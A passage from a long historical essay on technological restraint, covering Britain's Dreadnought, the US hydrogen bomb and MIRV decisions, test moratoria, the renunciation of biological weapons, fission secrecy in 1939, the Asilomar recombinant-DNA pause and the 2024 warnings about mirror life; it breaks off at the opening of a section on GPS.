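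His critics thought he had given up Britain's lead. Sir Frederick Richards, a former First Sea Lord, complained that Britain had declared its whole fleet obsolete when it was at its strongest. Germany could never have matched Britain's dozens of older battleships, but it now had to match only one new ship.

The critics were right that Britain could have waited a little longer. The first American ship of the new type entered service only in 1910, so British yards could probably have started a year or more later and still finished first. But going first disrupted Germany's plans. Germany began no battleships for nearly two years while it prepared a larger design, and it had to widen the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts. When Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, Britain had at least seven dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster, more lightly armoured type).

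By August 1914 Britain had 29 of these ships and Germany had about 17, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Britain's advantage in older battleships still in service was similar, at 40 to 22, or about 1.8 to 1. Britain had kept its lead after Fisher's decision, but doing so required an expensive new race. Germany was expanding its fleet anyway, so it is hard to say how much of that expense Britain would have avoided by waiting.

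Fisher also expected the submarine to transform naval war, and History Today's *The Torpedo* quotes his astonishment in 1904 that able colleagues did not see this. In 1917 German submarines came close to cutting off Britain's supplies. British shipyards could not win this contest as they had won the one over ironclads, because more battleships, or even more British submarines, would not have protected merchant ships. The navy began escorting convoys only after hundreds of ships had been lost.

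## What happened when the United States weighed giving up a weapons lead?

In the 1850s the Admiralty could let France build the first ironclad because it could watch the French yards and then outbuild them. A century later the United States could easily outbuild the Soviet Union in nuclear weapons but knew very little about what Soviet designers were working on. Its leaders still had to decide whether to hold back on the hydrogen bomb, nuclear tests, missiles with several warheads and biological weapons.

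### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had predicted it would take four or five years. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Army did not expect a Soviet bomb until 1960, and the Navy did not expect one until 1965.

Edward Teller and several other physicists and officials wanted to respond with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. It would get most of its energy from fusing light atoms, and they expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what they thought. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the group. Eight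 of its nine members met at the end of October, and none supported the crash programme.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) opposed developing the Super, a proposed hydrogen bomb, although it gave the bomb a better than even chance of working within five years. Six members warned that it could become "a weapon of genocide". The committee objected to no other weapons work, and it wanted more material for atomic bombs, more work on battlefield weapons, and research on using small amounts of fusion fuel to make atomic bombs more efficient.

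These six wanted the United States to renounce the Super unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted it to invite other countries to join a pledge. The six argued that an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union attacked with a Super, the large American stock of atomic bombs could answer just as effectively. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

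Nobody had a workable design for the Super in 1949, so the case doesn't meet the condition that the leader has a working technology to hold back. But the United States did have a large lead in atomic bombs. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, it had 56 in January 1949, while the Soviet Union didn't have enough plutonium for a second bomb until that November. The committee was relying on this lead, though it wasn't yet decisive. A military study had concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union.

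Supporters of the Super thought that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best. The chemist Harold Urey, who was unhappy about the weapon but supported it, wrote that to lose the arms race intentionally "will be to lose our liberties". President Truman agreed to go ahead on 31 January 1950 because, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011), he could not be sure that Stalin would hold back too. Six weeks later he ordered an all-out effort. By then the public knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had been spying for the Soviet Union.

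Within a year, calculations showed that the design they had debated would not work. *The H-Bomb* (Hirsch and Mathews, 1990) describes this failure using a secret history that the physicist Hans Bethe wrote in 1952. In early 1951, Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a different approach, which used an atomic bomb to compress separate fusion fuel. The Soviet Union tested a similar design three years after the United States did.

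| Date | Test | Yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | American "Mike", the first full test of the new approach | 10 |
| November 1952 | American "King", a very large atomic bomb | 0.5 |
| August 1953 | Soviet "Joe 4", an intermediate design that used some fusion fuel | 0.4 |
| March 1954 | American "Bravo", which could be adapted for aircraft | 15 |
| November 1955 | First Soviet test of a design like Teller and Ulam's | about 1.6 |

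### What would waiting have cost?

Herbert York was the first director of Livermore, a laboratory set up in 1952 largely to speed up work on the hydrogen bomb. In the article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) and then in his book *The Advisors*, he estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the United States would give up the Super but keep improving its atomic bombs, and that the Soviet Union would ignore this restraint.

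1. The Soviet Union tests Joe 4 in August 1953, as it really did. The United States has already tested King, which is slightly more powerful, so it has not fallen behind.
2. American monitors detect that Joe 4 used fusion, and the United States starts a crash programme. At the pace of the real one, it tests a bomb like Mike in April 1956. York thought that faster computers and earlier fusion experiments might bring this forward to September 1955.
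3. In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union tests its full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, as it really did. The United States is then somewhere between two months ahead and five months behind.
4. In the case York thought most probable, Soviet designers have no American test to show them that a much better design exists. They don't find one until 1957 or 1958, and the United States stays ahead.

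At worst, waiting would have turned a three-year lead into roughly a tie. York thought this would have mattered little, because it takes years to turn a successful test into a large stock of weapons. By common estimates, the United States had about 2,400 nuclear weapons in 1955 and the Soviet Union about 200. Waiting would also have created some chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin, would come to power before either country had a hydrogen bomb. York thought the chance that they could have stopped its development was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

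York's estimate is weakest on how quickly the United States would have caught up. Bethe wrote in 1952 that the new design came from "a series of accidents", including the choice of one experiment over two others for a test in 1951. He thought the failure of the original design would have led nearly every scientist to give up. If the discovery depended on luck, a programme that started in 1953 could have taken much longer than York assumed. But Soviet designers reached a similar design within about three years, which suggests that the discovery depended less on luck than Bethe thought, unless the American tests helped them.

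York thought that fallout from the 1952 Mike test might have helped the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews made a stronger case for this in 1990. Debris from such a bomb carries signs that the fuel was highly compressed, and British scientists learned the key to the design from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the Soviet Union would have needed about three years to analyse Mike's fallout and build its own bomb. Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, another senior government scientist, had tried to get the test postponed, partly because they thought the Soviet Union would learn a lot from it.

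Soviet records that opened in the 1990s don't support the fallout theory. The historian David Holloway concludes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike. He relies on the work of German Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who had access to closed archives. Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996) shows that in November 1953, a year after Mike, the Soviet government ordered a larger version of Joe 4's design, which turned out to be a dead end. The designers found the better approach only in March and April 1954. They would hardly have spent 1953 pursuing a dead end if they had already learned the secret. They had tried to learn it from debris. Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, recalled that he and a colleague collected fresh snow to test, but a chemist accidentally poured the sample down the drain.

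Goncharov thinks Bravo spurred the Soviet designers on, because such a large explosion proved that an effective design existed. The historian Gennady Gorelik disagrees in Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea*. He finds no evidence that anyone in the Soviet project knew how powerful Bravo was, and thinks Sakharov found the answer independently. Thomas Reed, a former American weapons designer, suspects a spy was involved. No documents survive from the crucial weeks to settle the question.

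The Soviet team was probably close to working out the design anyway. One member had been urging the others since 1952 to use one bomb to compress another, and Sakharov and a colleague sketched such a weapon in January 1954, more than six weeks before Bravo. York's date of 1957 or 1958 therefore looks too late. His worst case is more plausible, since it has the Soviet Union getting the bomb as early as it actually did.

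Goncharov also found that Soviet officials had recommendations for a hydrogen bomb programme ready by mid-1949 but made no decision until Truman announced his. They discussed the bomb within four days and ordered its development on 26 February 1950. American restraint might not have stopped them, however, because a Soviet team had been studying the bomb since 1948 and Sakharov had already invented the design that became Joe 4. According to EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he later wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation as either a trick or stupidity, and would have taken advantage of it. Sakharov's view doesn't undermine York's worst case, which doesn't depend on Soviet goodwill.

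York's estimate leaves out the effect of fear. The first Soviet atomic bomb shocked officials and members of Congress even though it arrived when the scientists had said it would. A Soviet hydrogen bomb with no American equivalent would have caused much more alarm, even if the United States had ten times as many weapons. Truman also had to decide without York's hindsight, since the United States had no information about the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme until Joe 4 exploded. The committee was probably right that the country could safely wait, but nobody could have shown Truman that in 1950.

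### A moratorium without inspectors

In March 1958, just after finishing a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing. The United States and Britain finished their own tests and stopped at the end of October, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union tested twice more in early November, then stopped as well.

A halt to nuclear testing suited the United States, which had carried out nearly 200 tests by then, against about 80 by the Soviet Union. It would preserve that lead and end the fallout that was alarming people around the world. Teller and other opponents argued that the Soviet Union could test secretly underground, and that American laboratories would lose good people if they had nothing to test.

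The moratorium was only a set of separate promises. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet Union promised not to resume unless the Western powers did. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. During the moratorium, Los Alamos ran about 35 underground experiments, each with a nuclear yield smaller than that of a pound of ordinary explosive. Eisenhower decided they were too small to count as tests.

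On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists that tests would resume that autumn. Sakharov passed him a note arguing that this would help the United States more than the Soviet Union, and Khrushchev scolded him for it over lunch. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*, Khrushchev also told Sakharov to build a 100-megaton bomb in time for the new series. The Soviet Union announced its decision on 30 August and began testing two days later. It carried out nearly 60 tests in just over two months, including one of the 100-megaton bomb at half power.

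The United States was much less prepared. It resumed underground testing within about two weeks, but it did not resume testing in the atmosphere, where it could try out larger weapons, until 25 April 1962. For almost eight months, the Soviet Union was the only superpower testing in the open air.

Kennedy told Americans in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had made substantial gains, and that more than half of its tests were meant to develop new weapons. He warned that it might overtake the United States if it kept testing alone, but did not say it had already done so. The United States then had about nine times as many nuclear weapons, so a few months of one-sided tests could not reverse its lead.

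The 50-megaton explosion probably contributed little to the Soviet gains, since a bomb that size was too big to have much military use. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021) reports that officials in the Kennedy administration took the bomb more seriously in private than they admitted, and may have considered copying it, though the United States never did.

Kennedy said the country should never again offer a moratorium without inspections. In 1963 he signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance, but left underground tests legal. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services, supported the treaty on the condition that the United States kept its laboratories strong and stayed ready to resume testing quickly. If the United States had met those conditions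 from 1958, the Soviet Union would have had a much shorter head start.

### Missiles with several warheads

In August 1968 the United States first tested missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. These missiles are called MIRVs, after the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles that carry the warheads. They were a cheap way to overwhelm the defences the Soviet Union was building around Moscow, and they let the United States add warheads without building more missiles.

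The argument for waiting was that the Soviet Union had larger missiles, which could carry more warheads once its engineers learned to make MIRVs. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. MIRVs therefore make striking first more attractive, and each country knows the other may be considering a first strike too.

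In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that the United States and the Soviet Union suspend their new strategic weapons. That month, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), his negotiators offered to ban MIRV testing and deployment. But they also asked for inspections on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders had consistently refused. The Soviet side offered to ban production and deployment but allow tests. This would have let its engineers catch up, and the United States could not have checked what Soviet factories were making.

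Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted to try harder for a ban on MIRVs. A ban on flight tests would have been the easiest part to check, because each country could follow the other's missile tests by radar. But by 1970 it would have left the United States with a tested technology and the Soviet Union with none, so Soviet leaders had little reason to accept it. A ban would have been fairer before August 1968, while neither country had tested MIRVs, but the United States did not offer to limit them until it had finished developing its own.

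The United States began deploying MIRVs in June 1970. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited the number of missile launchers on each side but not the number of warheads, which gave both sides more reason to put several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them within about two years, ending an American lead of roughly five years.

The largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, eventually carried up to ten warheads. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s, which together could carry 3,080 warheads, enough to aim two at each of the 1,054 American missile silos and have 972 left over. American governments spent years and billions of dollars looking for ways to protect their land-based missiles. In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser when the United States deployed MIRVs, told reporters, "I wish I had thought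 through the implications of a MIRVed world".

Kissinger's regret is understandable, but the damage was limited. About half of American strategic warheads were on submarines, which the Soviet Union could not reliably find, so the United States could have retaliated with terrible force even if a Soviet attack had destroyed every silo. The Soviet Union might also have developed MIRVs even if the United States had waited. Still, the United States gained very little from its lead. It had several thousand extra warheads for a few years, when it already had enough to deter an attack, and then faced a much longer threat to its silos.

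In 1993 the American and Russian presidents agreed to remove multiple warheads (MIRVs) from land-based missiles, but the treaty never took effect. The United States had cut its own land-based missiles to one warhead each by 2014, while Russia kept several on many of its missiles. The United States did not need to match Russia's multiple-warhead missiles because it still had missile submarines at sea.

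### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. The decision did not depend on what other countries did, and a few months later he extended it to toxins. The American programme dated from the Second World War and had produced working weapons and tested them in large field trials. It was probably the most advanced in the world. The government had destroyed its stock by 1973.

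Nixon's advisers had two main reasons for giving up biological weapons. The first was that the weapons had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons acted slowly, their effects were hard to predict, and they could harm the side that used them. The United States didn't need them for retaliation either. According to his speechwriter William Safire, Nixon said that if anyone used germs against the United States, it would respond with nuclear weapons.

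The second reason was that other countries could copy the weapons. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, pointed out that the United States benefited from nuclear weapons being too expensive for most countries. A cheap weapon that could also kill huge numbers of people would take away that advantage, and American research was helping to show how to make one. Britain feared Lord Dundonald's sulphur plan for much the same reason, since the strongest power has the most to lose from a weapon that anyone can afford.

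Politics also made the decision easier. Critics at home and abroad were attacking America's use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army chemical testing ground in Utah. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making biological weapons, but Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, favoured giving them up.

In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention that banned developing, producing or possessing biological weapons. It did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The American government could accept such weak terms because it had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, whether or not others did.

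The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 while greatly expanding its own weapons programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian research organisation. Soviet officials may have believed that the United States was cheating too. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later reported that American intelligence had used double agents to feed them false stories about a secret American programme. If his account is right, the United States had damaged the credibility of its own renunciation.

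In 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but could not prove it. Firm evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, but Russia never opened its main military biological sites to foreign inspectors.

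This was probably the largest known violation of any arms control treaty, but it did the United States little military harm. The Soviet Union could already destroy American cities with nuclear weapons, and the United States could still retaliate with its own. The secret weapons would have been more dangerous in an attack that the United States could not trace, or in one too small to make a nuclear response believable. The programme also endangered bystanders, as the deaths in Sverdlovsk showed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid to keep its weapons scientists in peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

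### When a leader can afford to be cheated

The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme after Sverdlovsk, Pasechnik's defection or Yeltsin's admission. Biological weapons of its own would not have protected it from Soviet ones, and a new American programme would have encouraged other countries to start their own.

The United States also stopped producing chemical weapons in 1969, but it kept a large stock, including nerve agents. In 1987 the Reagan administration resumed production, arguing that American forces in Europe needed modern chemical weapons to deter the larger Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union was the rival in both cases, and the United States had better evidence about Soviet chemical weapons than about Soviet biological ones. The main difference from biological weapons was that American military leaders thought they needed chemical ones.

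The United States' ability to detect cheating mattered less than whether it thought it would fall behind. It knew the test moratorium was ending before the first Soviet explosion, and it resumed its own tests about two weeks later because it thought it would otherwise lose ground. It lacked firm proof of the Soviet biological weapons programme for well over a decade after the convention, but it kept to its renunciation because it had nothing to catch up on.

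By the same reasoning, York's estimate suggests that the United States could have given up the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and survived Soviet cheating, because it had so many atomic bombs. But a president has to believe this before the rival acts. Most of Nixon's civilian advisers agreed in 1969 that the country could do without biological weapons, while Truman's advisers were divided over the hydrogen bomb in 1950. If the committee had been wrong that atomic bombs were enough, Truman would have had no other weapon to fall back on.

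## Can scientists hold back a technique they lead in?

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 could only advise, because the decision belonged to the president. Three other groups tried to hold back work they controlled. Physicists tried to keep results on nuclear fission out of print in 1939, and biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments in 1974. In 2024 researchers warned against building "mirror" bacteria, which some of them had been working towards.

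### Fission

In December 1938, German chemists found that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released enough neutrons to cause two more, about 80 rounds would split nearly a kilogram of uranium in roughly a millionth of a second. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, had worried about such chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews.

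On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, told Joliot that he was studying fission too but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in mid-March Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had just found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to a journal on 16 March, the day after Germany invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, but Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. Nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which helps determine whether a chain reaction is possible. Szilard argued that Joliot would eventually have to withhold his results too, because the Americans could read his work while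 he could not read theirs.

On 31 March Szilard's friends cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would hold them back. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a group in Washington agreed to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

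Joliot's group replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because the American press already knew about the Washington group's work. Szilard answered that this work concerned a harmless side effect. Joliot decided to publish anyway.

Joliot believed in open science, and he expected nuclear power stations long before bombs. He also needed to be first to raise money for the power stations. Above all, his group didn't believe that everyone would keep to such an unusual pact, which seemed to come from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more convincing. Fermi's actual letter had given Joliot good reason to think Columbia would publish first.

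On 22 April the French group reported that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the report convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments. Only the Paris and Columbia groups had been doing this kind of experiment, so an agreement between them might have delayed the news, though probably not for long, since the discovery of fission itself was public.

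A year later, physicists began withholding papers one at a time. In February 1940 Szilard held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, took Szilard's side. At Princeton, Louis Turner agreed to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, that was suitable for bombs.

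In June two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards that element without seeing its connection to bombs. The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. He promised that authors would eventually get credit, with the original date. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. As France collapsed, Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. When Berkeley scientists discovered plutonium that December, they sent two letters to a journal but withheld the details until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

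The American measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons was probably the most valuable secret. German physicists made their own measurement, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many, and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy may well have kept Germany from building a working reactor. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, but this seems doubtful because Germany would still have needed an enormous industry to make a bomb.

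The halt in publishing also drew attention to the research. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the army, noticed that Western scientists had stopped publishing on fission. Meer's *The development of the Soviet atomic bomb* says he told Stalin that this was suspicious and urged him to act. Stalin started a small programme around the end of that year. An archive's summary of a letter from Igor Kurchatov, who directed the programme, attributes its creation to intelligence reports as well as pressure from Soviet scientists, so Flerov's deduction was only part of the reason.

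Flerov could work out that the Americans had a secret, but not what it was. Soviet physicists, like the Germans, did not seriously consider carbon at first. Breit's committee had let some harmless papers through, but evidently too few to hide the gap in publications.

### Gene splicing

The pause that biologists publicly announced in the 1970s began with one laboratory. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz mentioned the plan at a summer course that June (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). Robert Pollack, who taught the course, contacted Berg and urged him to stop. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he suspended the work that winter. His laboratory had already joined the virus's DNA to bacterial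 DNA, but it never put the result into living cells.

Berg's group lost the lead because of this caution. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague found a much easier way to join DNA. Stanley Cohen, who worked down the hall at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), used it on bacterial genes. By March 1973 they had bacteria copying the combined DNA. John Morrow, another of Berg's students, then helped them do the same with frog DNA before Berg knew about it. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, naming only Cohen and Boyer as inventors.

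Berg still won a Nobel Prize in 1980, but Mertz and Morrow never got legal recognition as inventors. Szilard had worried that holding back results would hurt young physicists, and suggested extra pay for those who gave up publishing before they were established.

Berg's decision had changed who did the first experiments but had not delayed them much. A wider pause required the other leaders in the field to take part. On 26 July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, or join DNA from animal viruses to other DNA. They asked only for care in experiments with animals' own genes.

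About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975. They agreed to let most recombinant DNA research resume, with stricter safety rules for potentially more dangerous experiments and a continued ban on a few. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, immediately adopted their draft as interim rules and issued full guidelines in June 1976.

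Cook-Deegan reports in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that there were no known violations of the seven-month voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and many of those relied on Boyer's laboratory for a key enzyme. Most also depended on the same public funders, who could punish anyone who went ahead. The letter proposing the pause called for a meeting to review it, so each group knew its experiments would be delayed by only months. Each group could also continue most of its other work. With only one case, it is hard to tell which of these factors mattered most.

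Scientists followed the rules less closely once the prizes were larger. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, put the rat insulin gene into bacteria using a DNA carrier that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. He seems to have misunderstood the rule. But the team learned of the problem on 4 February and, Yi notes, kept working with the bacteria. Ullrich destroyed them in March and repeated the experiment with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first. His superiors announced the success in May without mentioning the breach.

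In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the rules by treating two patients abroad with recombinant DNA. He had to resign as department head and lost several grants, which shows how much power the funders had.

### The race to make insulin

At the time, people with diabetes depended on insulin from pigs and cattle. Several groups hoped to make human insulin in bacteria, including Genentech, which Boyer founded with the investor Robert Swanson, and Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard.

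| Date | Gilbert's group | Genentech |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | The city of Cambridge, where Harvard is, halts the riskier experiments in July | Boyer and Swanson found the company in April |
| February 1977 | Cambridge lifts its halt | Boyer arranges for chemists to build an artificial insulin gene |
| August 1977 | Still working on rat insulin | Bacteria make somatostatin, a simpler human hormone |
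| July 1978 | Bacteria make a form of rat insulin | Work on human insulin continues |
| Late summer 1978 | An attempt at human insulin fails in England | Bacteria make human insulin on 24 August, and the company announces it on 6 September |
| 31 October 1978 | Harvard's own containment laboratory opens | Already has a contract with the drugmaker Eli Lilly |

Gilbert wanted to use the natural human gene. The federal rules allowed this only in laboratories with the highest level of containment, most of which belonged to the military. Even his work on rat genes had required him to borrow a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a year, according to *A Scientific Race* (Gil, 1978). Genentech's chemists instead assembled a gene from its chemical parts. The rules did not cover synthetic DNA, so the company could work in a rented warehouse with ordinary precautions. Arthur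 Riggs, a scientist it hired, later said the controversy had influenced the choice to use synthetic DNA.

Gilbert's group flew with its equipment to Porton Down, Britain's germ warfare centre, where it could use a suitable laboratory for a month. In the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls discovering back home that the supposed human gene was rat insulin from dirty glass plates the group had brought with it. Ullrich went to an Eli Lilly facility in France for the same reason and also failed, partly because of contamination.

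Yi argues that without Asilomar, someone other than Genentech might have won the insulin race. *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (Stern, 1995) gives reasons to doubt that the rules decided it. Success at Porton Down would only have brought Gilbert roughly level with Genentech, and his method was further from a commercial product. He had also lost time on an earlier approach that failed. University scientists preferred natural genes because they could learn more biology from them, while Genentech only needed the insulin.

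Even so, a group working in its own laboratory could have cleaned its glassware and tried again. Because of the rules, Gilbert had only a month in a borrowed laboratory, so an ordinary mistake delayed his next attempt by months, until at least January 1979 (Chira, 1978, *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked*).

Genentech did not defy the restrictions. Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, and the rules addressed the danger that natural DNA might bring along unknown and possibly harmful genes, which the company's method avoided. But the rules favoured anyone who could find a way around them. One way had become more promising in early 1976, a few months before the full guidelines, when another team announced that it had built an artificial gene. Eli Lilly began selling Genentech's insulin in 1983.

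### Was the pause a mistake?

Critics of Asilomar say that it left out the public. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer but did not. Signer, an MIT biologist, wanted to discuss eugenics and who should control the research. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, ruled out discussion of weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. The participants also did not openly debate Stanford's patent application. When one of Cohen's co-authors asked him about it at the meeting, he refused to discuss it.

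The criticism is fair, because the people writing the rules wanted to do the experiments and some stood to gain from them. A narrow agenda probably helped them agree in less than four days. But public debate followed anyway, in Cambridge in 1976 and at a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, where protesters sang "We shall not be cloned". Members of Congress introduced 16 bills to regulate the research over several years, and none became law.

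Other critics say that the scientists exaggerated the danger. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter and campaigned against regulation, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*. By late 1978 the NIH was relaxing its rules, partly because researchers had learned that bacteria usually can't use the natural genes of higher organisms. Some scientists had objected to caution from the start. At a meeting in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that faster progress against cancer might justify even five or ten deaths. Berg replied in effect that the people at risk would include outsiders who had no say.

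The risks turned out to be lower than feared, but nobody could have known that in 1974. The best defence of the pause is that it stopped only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, before anyone had a product to sell, and left scientists free to improve their methods of reading and building DNA. This defence doesn't cover the rules that followed, which lasted much longer and by 1978 were hindering Gilbert's group far more than the pause had hindered anyone.

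### Mirror life

Berg's colleagues postponed experiments they could have done almost immediately, but nobody can yet build mirror life. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but living things mostly use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that a mirror bacterium could be catastrophic. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) summarises their concern that it might evade immune defences and cause disease in people, animals and plants. Until then, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, most scientists who had thought about mirror life had expected it to be harmless because it would interact so little with ordinary life.

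Some of the 38 had been trying to create mirror life themselves. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her work towards a mirror cell after studying the risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the group believes nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria. The group did not ask scientists to stop all work on mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs because they last longer in the body.

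By stopping, these scientists gave up a line of research and perhaps some fame, but little else. The field was small and poorly funded, and its goal was probably decades away.

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy soon said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. A UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells. Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the risks, and the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of a fund linked to the people who wrote the warning.

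Governments have moved more slowly. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed starting with voluntary pledges and an international code of conduct, which could help prepare for regulation. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford et al., 2026) advised American officials to begin work on laws and treaties at the same time as quicker measures, because laws and treaties take so long. The pause still depended mainly on scientists' decisions and on what funders would pay for.

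Some scientists think the warning is overstated. Andrew Ellington, a biochemist at the University of Texas at Austin, has argued that mirror microbes are too far off to justify restrictions now. That distance makes the danger less urgent, but it also means researchers lose less by holding off. The estimate that mirror microbes are decades away also didn't account for help from AI, so it may already be too long. According to BBC Science Focus, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts.

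Almost everyone in the debate agrees that nobody should make a living mirror bacterium, but they disagree about where to stop the research that leads up to it. Other biologists are learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, and that work, combined with better mirror molecules, could make the last step much easier. If scientists stop only at that step, a single laboratory that never agreed to stop might one day be able to take it. If they stop earlier, they have more time to notice anyone who goes ahead, but they give up some research that could lead to new drugs.

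## How long do secret or rationed technologies stay exclusive?

A leader who holds something back has to guess how long outsiders will need to match it. The dates are now public for a few technologies that governments rationed or kept secret. The clearest cases are satellite navigation and two discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics of protecting messages. In late 2026 American officials had to make the same guess about weaknesses that AI models had found in the codes protecting the internet.

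### The deliberate error in GPS

The American military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), whose satellites broadcast the time. A receiver measures how long each signal took to arrive, then calculates its position from its distances to several satellites. The signals travel about 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so a tiny timing error makes the calculated position wrong.

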